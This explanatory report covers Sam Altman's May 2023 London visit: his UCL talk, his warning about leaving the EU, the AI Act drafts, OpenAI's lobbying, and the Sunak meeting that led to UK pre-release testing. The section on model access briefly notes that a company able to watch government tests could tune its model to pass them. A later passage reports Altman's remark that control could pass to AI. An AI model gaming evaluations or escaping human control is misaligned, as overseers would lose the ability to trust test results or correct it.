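# Sam Altman's May 2023 visit to London: the UCL talk, the EU warning, Downing Street and the protest

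## The London stop and what Altman said at UCL

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 May 2023, during a world tour, he spoke to a packed hall at University College London (UCL). That same day he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union, met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, and talked with demonstrators outside the hall.

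### Background to the visit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman later said the company had thought it would be "a medium deal". The chatbot gained 100 million users within two months, according to Fortune (2023), and competitors launched their own. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, its best model at the time of the London visit.

In April, ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) listed 17 cities for the tour, including London. By the end of June, Altman's team had visited 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). The company said the purpose was to hear from users, developers, policymakers and the public. The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* described the trip as a way to calm the fears that ChatGPT had stirred up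 and to get ahead of the debate about regulation. Before London, Altman had met the French president and the prime ministers of Poland and Spain.

Most of what Altman said on the tour depended on two ideas about future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI says it aims to build, means AI as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The Verge used the terms interchangeably, but OpenAI distinguishes them, and the difference matters because Altman wanted the strictest rules only for systems that might become superintelligent. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what people intend, and only that.

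Altman had set out his position on regulation eight days before the UCL talk, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Senator John Kennedy asked him how the government should control AI. Altman said he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could revoke the licence, as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him, Altman agreed that such an agency should "clearly" have the power to put a developer out of business. He cited the UN's nuclear agency as a precedent, according to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). But he told Graham that the regulator need not be a world organisation as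 long as some set of controls had global effect. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with Altman about the agency, telling the same hearing that she did not think a new one was necessary.

The nuclear comparison became a written proposal on 22 May, two days before the UCL talk. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies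 could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, then individual countries could impose it. The three also suggested an agreement among the leading developers to limit how fast AI capability grows each year.

Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit of this kind. The three men gave no figure for the threshold, but they placed the systems of 2023 below it and thought the risks of those systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence, which they wrote would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

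### The Oxford Guild talk and the developers' meeting

Besides speaking at UCL, Altman answered questions at the Londoner, a new hotel, at an event for the Oxford Guild, a student business society. Its chairman, Abbas Kazmi, moderated. Sources disagree on the date. Eze Vidra, a venture capitalist who attended, gave it as 23 May in VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman’s talk in London* (2023). Kazmi's notice, Locals' *In Conversation with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI* (2023), gives noon on Wednesday 24 May. The organiser's date is probably right, and a noon start would have left the afternoon free for UCL, but a late change of day would also explain Vidra's date.

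According to Vidra's notes, Altman told this audience that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are part of the path to AGI, and that superintelligence will come sooner than people think. He expected it to be billions of cooperating agents, like a society of billions of people, rather than one giant model. His main worry was that AGI might arrive before society was ready for it. He also mentioned the danger of people using it to create new pathogens.

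He was less reassuring about work than he would be at UCL. He said that AI could so far automate only tasks, not whole jobs, but that in the long run many current jobs would disappear, and faster than in earlier technological changes. He thought the EU's draft AI Act might stifle innovation as written. He also said that any company of OpenAI's size should be able to cope with regulatory requirements, which seems at odds with his "cease operating" remark to reporters at UCL.

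That same week Altman met privately with about 20 software developers. Public knowledge of the meeting comes from one of them, Raza Habib, who described it in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, a post on the website of his London start-up, Humanloop. The page now carries a notice that the content was removed at OpenAI's request. Plushcap's *Humanloop on HN* dates discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News to 31 May, and discussion of its removal to 3 June. By then copies were circulating, and the text survives on the reading service Readwise.

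The main theme was a shortage of GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. Developers complained that OpenAI's service was slow and unreliable, and Altman blamed most of this on the shortage. The shortage was also holding back a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). Long inputs take a lot of computation because the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Altman still thought it plausible that models would be able to take in 100,000 to a million tokens within the year.

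Several developers were nervous about building on OpenAI's models because OpenAI might launch products that competed with theirs. Altman said it would release no further products beyond ChatGPT, which he saw becoming a "super smart assistant for work". Habib wrote that Altman wanted rules for future models but did not think existing ones were dangerous, and that he thought restricting or banning them would be "a big mistake". Altman was also considering open-sourcing GPT-3, an older model, but had held off partly because he doubted that many people could run a model that large.

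Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, brought the story to a wider public on 5 June, with no immediate comment from OpenAI or Habib. Kahn reported that OpenAI's future models would be only two or three times bigger than GPT-4, whereas Habib had written that they would probably double or triple in size every year, which compounds to something much larger. Habib's post is one participant's paraphrase, not a transcript. However, it agrees closely with what Altman was saying in public that week about regulation and open source, which is some reason to trust the rest.

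### On stage at UCL

The UCL event filled a 985-seat basement auditorium. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, described a queue outside that ran up several flights of stairs and most of the way down a city block. After the event, admirers surrounded Altman for selfies and business advice. During the event, the writer Azeem Azhar first interviewed Altman. Three others then joined them, according to Bhonsle-Allemand in *Is AI a cause for concern?*: David Barber, director of UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence; Yvonne Rogers, director of its Interaction Centre; and Margaret McCabe, founder of Debate Mate. Although Altman shared the stage with these speakers, the press quoted him almost exclusively.

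Altman wanted regulation to be "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional US approach". The same words appear in The Verge and in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). Kahn took them to mean a point between American laissez-faire and Europe's readiness to step in early. Altman's reason was that too many rules could hurt smaller companies and the open-source movement, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use and modify. He said that stopping that movement "would be a real shame".

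The phrase alone commits Altman to very little, since it mentions no duty or regulator, but his remarks about superintelligence make it clearer. He said that if someone worked out how to build one, "some global rules" would be appropriate, and the world should take the matter at least as seriously as nuclear material. Reporters transcribed this remark slightly differently, but in both versions he limits it to the very largest systems, which "could give birth to superintelligence". So he was asking for heavy regulation of those systems and very little for the rest, as in the post of 22 May.

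When the conversation turned to disinformation, Altman worried less about existing propaganda campaigns growing in volume than about AI systems tailoring messages to a single person, and pointed to their "interactive, personalized, persuasive ability". Azhar imagined a machine phoning someone and persuading them in an artificial voice, which Altman agreed would be a challenge. He said companies that keep their models private can build in guardrails, but users of an open model can remove them. He did not conclude that open models needed restricting. Regulation "could help some", he said, but people would also have to learn to be more sceptical, as they did when Photoshop made it easy to alter photographs.

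He also argued, as Perrigo reported, that social media platforms matter more to disinformation than language models do, because a false text does little harm until somebody spreads it. He had made a similar point in the Senate, where he described ChatGPT as a "single-player experience". The argument works for fake news articles and mass-produced posts, but not for the persuasive phone calls he and Azhar had just discussed, which reach their targets without a social media platform.

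Altman was very hopeful about the economy. His "basic model of the world" is that the costs of intelligence and energy are the two limits on what people can do. If both became much cheaper, he said, the poor would gain more than the rich, presumably because the rich can already afford doctors, lawyers and tutors. He expected the technology to restore the productivity growth missing from recent decades, to reduce inequality, and to leave "way more jobs on the other side". But this argument leaves out that most people also sell intelligence, through their work, and a fall in its price could cut their wages by more than it cuts their bills. Altman seems to have seen some of the problem, because he also said on stage that society would have to "think about distribution of wealth differently". He told Perrigo afterwards that OpenAI would start to speak publicly about redistribution in 2024, when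 its five-year study of universal basic income was due to end.

Most strikingly, Altman said he believed that aligning superintelligent systems was "a technically solvable problem", and that OpenAI had published many ideas on how to do it. He was more confident of this than he had been a few years earlier, and "pretty happy about the trajectory things are currently on", partly because his idea of superintelligence had changed. He used to imagine one extremely capable system, which would be inherently very dangerous. Now he pictured individuals using billions or trillions of copies of ever better tools, and superintelligence emerging from what people and tools discovered together.

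Neither point is evidence that alignment works. Two days earlier he and his co-authors had called the safety of superintelligence "an open research question". A problem can be both open and solvable, but an audience that heard only "solvable" would have come away more optimistic. The point about trillions of copies also leaves out that copies of one model share its flaws, so if the model were badly aligned, every copy would be too.

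### The objection about present harms

Critics doubted that Altman should have been talking about superintelligence. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told The Verge the week before that people like him "position accountability right out into the future". She wanted lawmakers to deal with harms that AI was already causing, such as faulty predictions in policing, racially biased facial recognition and the spread of misinformation. On this view, a regulator for machines that do not exist yet would place no burden on OpenAI and would draw attention away from those harms.

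Altman answered his critics in *What should the limits be?* (2023), a Guardian interview from the same trip. He said the same people accuse OpenAI of neglecting short-term harms and of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules so burdensome that only OpenAI and a few other big companies could afford to comply. The two charges are compatible, though he evidently found them hard to reconcile. A company might want costly licences for future systems, to keep newcomers out, and no new rules for the products it already sells. His stronger point was that the problems arrive on different timescales, with sophisticated disinformation first and cybersecurity a little later. He said all of them need attention, but OpenAI talks more about AGI because its own mission concerns AGI.

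The best reply to West, which goes a little further than Altman's, is that a legislature can restrict police forecasting and facial recognition by separate laws, whether or not it also licenses the largest models. Those products mostly come from other companies. There is also little sign that Altman's warnings distracted the senators who heard them, since they asked him about songwriters' copyright, false information about polling places and the survival of local newspapers.

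West's complaint has more force against OpenAI's written proposal. In it, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned against watering down the focus on superintelligence by applying similar standards to much weaker technology, which they said included the systems of the day. By their own account, the regime they were asking for would not have covered anything OpenAI was selling in May 2023, so the proposal left the harms on West's list to existing laws. This does not show that the talk of superintelligence was a trick, since somebody who sincerely feared it might draw the line in the same place.

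### Three statements and what came of them

OpenAI did not keep to the assurance Habib reported, that it would release no products beyond ChatGPT. In 2025 Altman gave Stratechery an interview about building a consumer technology company, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI also made a short-video product with its video model Sora, but later gave Sora up to put staff and computing power into coding agents, programs that write software on their own. Altman explained that decision in a July 2026 interview, which 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is another product beyond ChatGPT and is aimed at programmers. Altman may well have meant what he told the developers in 2023, but those who worried about competing with their own supplier had good reason to.

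At the Oxford Guild talk, Altman said that OpenAI would release some open models. It eventually did so in August 2025, publishing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models that anyone can download, run and modify. Both were new models, not GPT-3, which he had mentioned to the developers.

His growing confidence in alignment is harder to check, because he has not withdrawn the claim that the problem is solvable, but his tone has changed. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 18 November he told the New York Times that control of the future could pass to AI by accident or by design, as EconoTimes reported in *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November he and Brockman called on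 AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" and as human capabilities grow. This is a narrower claim than the headline. Altman made the statement on X, and in the accompanying company blog post he called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Still, if he wants limits until confidence improves, he does not think there is enough of it yet, whereas in London he had been pleased with how things were going.

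Other parts of his thinking have barely changed. He still prefers many AIs to one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points to a podcast from that autumn on why Altman opposes a single superintelligence. The idea of a limit also goes back to the post of 22 May 2023, which described a cap on how much AI capability could grow in a year. The 2026 version instead limits how far AI may get ahead of people.

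## The warning that OpenAI might leave the EU

On the sidelines of the UCL panel, Altman spoke to reporters about the AI Act, the EU's draft law on artificial intelligence. He said OpenAI would comply if it could, "and if we can't, we'll cease operating", according to Perrigo. The company would try, he added, but there were "technical limits to what's possible". He had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act's wording, but called the law "not inherently flawed" and said that "the subtle details here really matter".

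Altman was most worried about the category of high-risk systems, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. Under the wording at the time, GPT-4 and ChatGPT might have counted as high-risk regardless of how people used them.

Altman told Reuters (2023) that the current draft "would be over-regulating", but that OpenAI had heard "it's going to get pulled back". He also suggested changing the definition of general-purpose AI, meaning AI usable for many tasks. Both comments make his warning that OpenAI might leave look like part of a negotiation. The warning alone is close to a truism, since a company that cannot obey a law must either leave or break it. It had force because he suggested that compliance might be technically impossible, but in the published quotations he named no requirement that OpenAI could not meet.

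### Why the draft could reach GPT-4

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by use. Hiring was on its list of high-risk uses, so a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to manage the software's risks, check its training data, document how it works and let people oversee it. The key term was "intended purpose", the use a provider intends for its system.

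GPT-4 has no single intended purpose. It can write a poem, fix a computer program or rank job applicants, and the company using it to rank applicants may be a customer OpenAI knows nothing about. The law could put all the duties on that customer, which cannot see how OpenAI trained the model, or on OpenAI, which cannot foresee every use. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all lobbied for the customer to carry the burden, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

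The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree on the AI Act. Each adopted its own version before they negotiated a common one, so in May 2023 there was more than one "current draft".

### GPT-4 under the Council's text

The governments had first considered a May 2022 draft from the Council of the European Union (2022) that applied most of the high-risk requirements directly to any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose. By the end of the year they had settled on a less direct approach, set out in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them through an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation. The Commission would have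 up to 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt the act. According to the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), a press release, it would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment.

GPT-4 fits the Council's definition of a general-purpose system, whose examples include question answering and translation. It would also have met the condition for the extra duties, since somebody could use it to rank job applicants. Article 4c exempted providers who, in good faith, excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exemption did not apply if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. With so many people using ChatGPT, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no such reason.

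Another clause may explain Altman's "technical limits". Where the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, providers of general-purpose AI would have had to substitute the system's possible high-risk uses. Read literally, this clause would have required OpenAI to do for every use on the list what a maker of hiring software does for one. But the Commission had to consider technical feasibility in the implementing act, which could have removed this difficulty. OpenAI could also have assessed its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The Council's text would probably have imposed high-risk duties on GPT-4, but nobody could have known in May 2023 how demanding they would be.

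The governments adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. But Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the general-purpose provisions had not changed since a draft of late September.

### GPT-4 under the Parliament's text

Altman's complaint fits the Parliament's version less well. On 11 May 2023, thirteen days before the UCL talk, two parliamentary committees approved a text with a separate category for foundation models. GPT-4 meets every part of the definition, which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

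Article 28b of this text would have required OpenAI to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks through design and testing, and to document GPT-4 for companies building on it. Because GPT-4 generates text, OpenAI would also have needed safeguards against illegal content and a public summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. These duties would have applied whether or not GPT-4 counted as high-risk.

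Perrigo described the Parliament's requirements for foundation models as fewer than those for high-risk systems. But *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, from the law firm Fieldfisher, called the duties "extremely far-reaching and complex" and predicted that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately if the text were in force. The list was shorter, but the duties were in the law itself, whereas the Council's depended on a later decision by the Commission. OpenAI might therefore not have found the Parliament's version easier.

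Copyright was especially contentious. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Reverses Threat to Leave Europe Due to Regulations* reported that OpenAI and European regulators already disagreed about disclosing training data. A company can have commercial and legal reasons, rather than technical limits, for keeping such data secret. But separating copyrighted from uncopyrighted text across much of the web is hard, so Altman may also have had the disclosure requirement in mind.

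On 14 June the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

### GPT-4 under the final Act

The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, which JD Supra summarised as keeping the risk categories and adding specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires all providers of these models to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. This summary is broader than the one the Parliament wanted, which covered only copyrighted content. OpenAI could not avoid these duties by offering a model only inside ChatGPT. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a model built into its maker's own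 product also counts as being on the market.

Models that pose a "systemic risk" are subject to further requirements, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reports of serious incidents and protection against hackers. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating draft from shortly before the deal, had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. OpenAI has never published the number of operations used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10^25. If they are right, GPT-4 would have been below the draft's threshold but is above the law's.

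The final Act gave Altman much of what he wanted on classification, since GPT-4 does not become high-risk merely because somebody could use it for hiring. However, it added duties for the most powerful models that neither earlier position contained in that form. A general-purpose product can also still count as high-risk in some circumstances. Dantas reports in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the Commission was still discussing draft guidelines on classification with an advisory forum in 2026.

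### The replies from Brussels and the retraction

Politicians responded on Thursday 25 May, the day after the remark. AFP reported that Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, tweeted that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" and rejected the claim that Europe was holding up generative AI, which does not appear in Altman's published remarks. Breton also pointed to his idea of a voluntary pact to help companies prepare before the law took effect. He told Reuters that the rules protected citizens and that "this cannot be bargained", as quoted in DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

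Three members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also responded (Coulter and Mukherjee, 2023). Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting, disputed Altman's prediction that the law would soften, saying "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon." He said the new provisions mainly concerned transparency, which he saw no reason for a company to avoid, and he invited Altman to put his concerns to the Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, its systems "aren't fit for the European market".

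Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, suspected that Altman was pushing his agenda with individual governments. He accepted that there might be some amendments but doubted they would change the overall direction. His answer was more realistic than Breton's, because the Parliament, the governments and the Commission were about to negotiate the rules that Breton said were not open to bargaining.

Coulter and Mukherjee also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels. OpenAI did not respond to their request for comment. But Perrigo reported that Altman said he had met EU regulators during the tour. Both reports could be true, because he could have met them elsewhere or by video. Chan (2023) found that Brussels was not on the list of European stops Altman tweeted, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Breton and two of the Parliament's lead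 negotiators that week.

On Friday 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and had "no plans to leave". Mukherjee and Coulter, in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, said this reversed a threat. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe* dated the tweet to Thursday night, probably because it was still Thursday in the United States, and noted that Altman had never said outright that OpenAI planned to leave.

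Taken literally, the tweet withdrew very little, since a company can have no plans to leave and still intend to do so if it cannot comply. But the tone had changed, and the commercial case for leaving was weak. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Coulter and Mukherjee that OpenAI was unlikely to give up a market of close to 500 million people. There was also a recent precedent in Italy, where the data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline in March and OpenAI brought it back after adding privacy measures.

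### OpenAI's lobbying in 2022

On 20 June, less than a month after the tweet, Perrigo published documents he had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act for a year. Three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the official record, were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that the employees had not explained "what good regulation should look like".

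In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it conceded that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It listed its precautions, such as prohibiting images of specific individuals, and called its approach "industry-leading". It also wanted to be able to update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

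The paper opposed an amendment that would have classified generative AI as high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Almost any good language model would meet that description. OpenAI recommended dropping the amendment and relying on another part of the Act, which required providers to label AI-generated content and tell users when they were dealing with a machine. It also asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that an AI could draft exam questions for a teacher to check, or write job descriptions, without counting as high-risk.

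The amendment did not appear in the Parliament's text of June 2023. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network, who reviewed the paper for Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it odd that a company that boasted of its safety measures would not accept them as a legal minimum. Leufer added that OpenAI largely got what it wanted from an exemption, inserted after September 2022, for systems that merely assist human decisions. The Council's text of December 2022 has such a clause, for output that is "purely accessory" to a decision.

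OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson said OpenAI had also supported the separate category for foundation models.

The documents prove that OpenAI asked for lighter treatment and that several of its requests matched later changes, but not that it caused those changes. Microsoft and Google were making similar arguments, with far larger lobbying operations. The governments had also moved away from directly applying the high-risk rules by late September 2022, the month OpenAI sent its paper. The paper therefore had little time to change their minds, though the June meeting could have contributed.

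The case that Altman's remark in London changed the law is weaker still. The Parliament's committees had created the separate category before he spoke, and the full Parliament kept it three weeks afterwards. Later negotiations changed the text, but some changes, such as the duties for models with systemic risk, increased the burden on OpenAI. Perrigo's reference to the "final text" of the law can mislead, because the June 2023 text was only the Parliament's opening position.

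### OpenAI in the EU since 2023

OpenAI stayed in the EU and expanded there, announcing a Dublin office in September 2023 and later adding offices in Paris, Brussels and Munich. Some products reached the EU late. ChatGPT's advanced voice mode arrived in October 2024, about a month after its wider release, and the video generator Sora arrived at the end of February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. These delays are poor evidence for Altman's warning, since the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and other European laws, such as data protection law, could explain the delays just as well.

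In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how providers can comply with those rules. OpenAI announced the next day that it would sign, while Meta refused. OpenAI's decision suggests that it thought it could accept the final Act. It is unknown whether the company could have complied with the drafts that Altman criticised, because neither became law.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Providers of models already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027 to publish a training summary, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission unit responsible, is now investigating whether providers have published adequate summaries,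 and those that haven't may be fined, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL's researchers found 80 summaries and criticised vague and incomplete information, which suggests that the disclosure rule has so far revealed less than its supporters hoped.

The high-risk rules, which were Altman's main worry, have been delayed. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes this to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. Under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the rules for AI in regulated products will apply only from August 2028, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The same package moved the duty to mark AI-generated content to 2 December 2026. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2026), negotiators were still discussing in April 2026 whether the AI Office or national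 authorities should supervise products built on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT.

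## The meeting with Rishi Sunak and what came of it

On the evening of 24 May, hours after criticising the EU's draft AI law, Altman met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, whose government had decided not to write such a law. The technology secretary, Chloe Smith, joined the meeting at Downing Street, as did two of Altman's competitors, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The joint statement that followed, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records much more discussion than agreement. The participants discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps the companies might take, and international cooperation on safety and regulation.

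The three executives' commitments were vaguer. They agreed to work with the government to keep its approach up to date with the technology, and to "work closely" with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding. They and Sunak also committed to making sure that society benefits from AI. None of this was binding. The statement sets no deadline or penalty, and it does not mention access to the companies' models, which turned out to be the most important result of the talks.

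TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit planned for the autumn, and got each of them to agree that British officials could test new models before release.

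The declaration sounds like the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, did not publish until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it early, or people may remember two conversations as one. It is therefore uncertain how much of the deal on access dates from that evening.

### British policy before the meeting

The government had published its plans for AI on 29 March 2023, in a white paper (a formal policy document) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Unlike the EU, Britain would pass no new AI law and create no new regulator, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Government adopts a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority would deal with AI in their own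 fields. *UK Government’s new AI white paper confirms sector-by-sector approach to regulation* lists the five principles they were to consider:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

This works reasonably well for a product with one use. If hiring software discriminates against women, the equality commission can investigate. But no regulator on the list had the job of examining a model like GPT-4 before its release, when nobody yet knew what people would use it for. The taskforce had the expertise, or soon would, but it had no legal powers.

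Eight days before the London meeting, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The British government had just ruled out a new regulator. The joint statement, which Altman put his name to, doesn't mention licensing or show any disagreement about it. It describes the white paper's approach as "agile" and includes a promise from the executives to help that approach keep pace. Altman may have raised licensing in private.

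Sunak's emphasis was changing, though he kept the same policy on legislation. In *Sunak discusses rules to limit risk of AI with tech leaders*, Ebrahimi described him as "hardening his tone" less than two months after the white paper.

### The promise of access to models

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said his government was spending more on AI safety than any other, and that Britain would host the first global summit on the subject.

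The word "or" let the companies choose between early and priority access. Early access means officials see a model before the public does, but priority access could apply to a model already on sale. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). Sunak's staff did not know either; TIME reported that they had negotiated the wording but not the technical details.

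The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, officials could have run the models on secure government computers and studied how they worked inside. But anyone with the weights has the model, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. They also feared that other governments, democratic or not, would ask for the same. Officials decided they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

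Testing on the companies' own computers created another problem, because a company that could watch the tests could also adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models. Geoffrey Irving, then the chief scientist of the government's testing team, said they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A model that can give detailed experimental advice on the harmless virus can also give it on the dangerous one.

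### Bletchley Park and the first tests

Altman attended the summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Britain wanted the participants to recognise the most extreme risks in writing. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted a draft that warned of the potential for "significant, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the final declaration.

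The declaration has "serious" where the draft had "significant", so Sunak got the warning he wanted. He also announced that governments and leading companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". This went further than the June pledge because it specified testing before release.

The testers would come from the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

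Access came slowly. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release, and only Google DeepMind had. OpenAI could have argued that it was keeping to the June wording, which did not specify a model or a date. The report is harder to reconcile with what Sunak announced at Bletchley.

The first OpenAI model that the institute is known to have tested before release was o1, which became available to the public in September 2024, 15 months after Sunak's speech. OpenAI disclosed the test in the documents it published with the model. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. The other two were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks.

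OpenAI did eventually do what Sunak had said it would, but it is less clear how much safer this made anyone. The institute often keeps private both its results and whether a company acted on them, and it does not certify models as safe. Irving said the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies.

Access did not become automatic either. Google DeepMind, the one company Politico had found sharing its models, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the institute access, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. The company said it had shared the model with the institute, but evidently did so only after release. Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rules required developers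 to share anything.

### Who was in the room

The only people from outside government named in the joint statement are the heads of three companies that any rules would have bound. Nobody at the meeting represented workers, smaller companies or the researchers who thought present harms were more urgent. Sunak faced the same complaint shortly before the Bletchley summit, when more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to him that the summit was shutting out the people AI would affect most.

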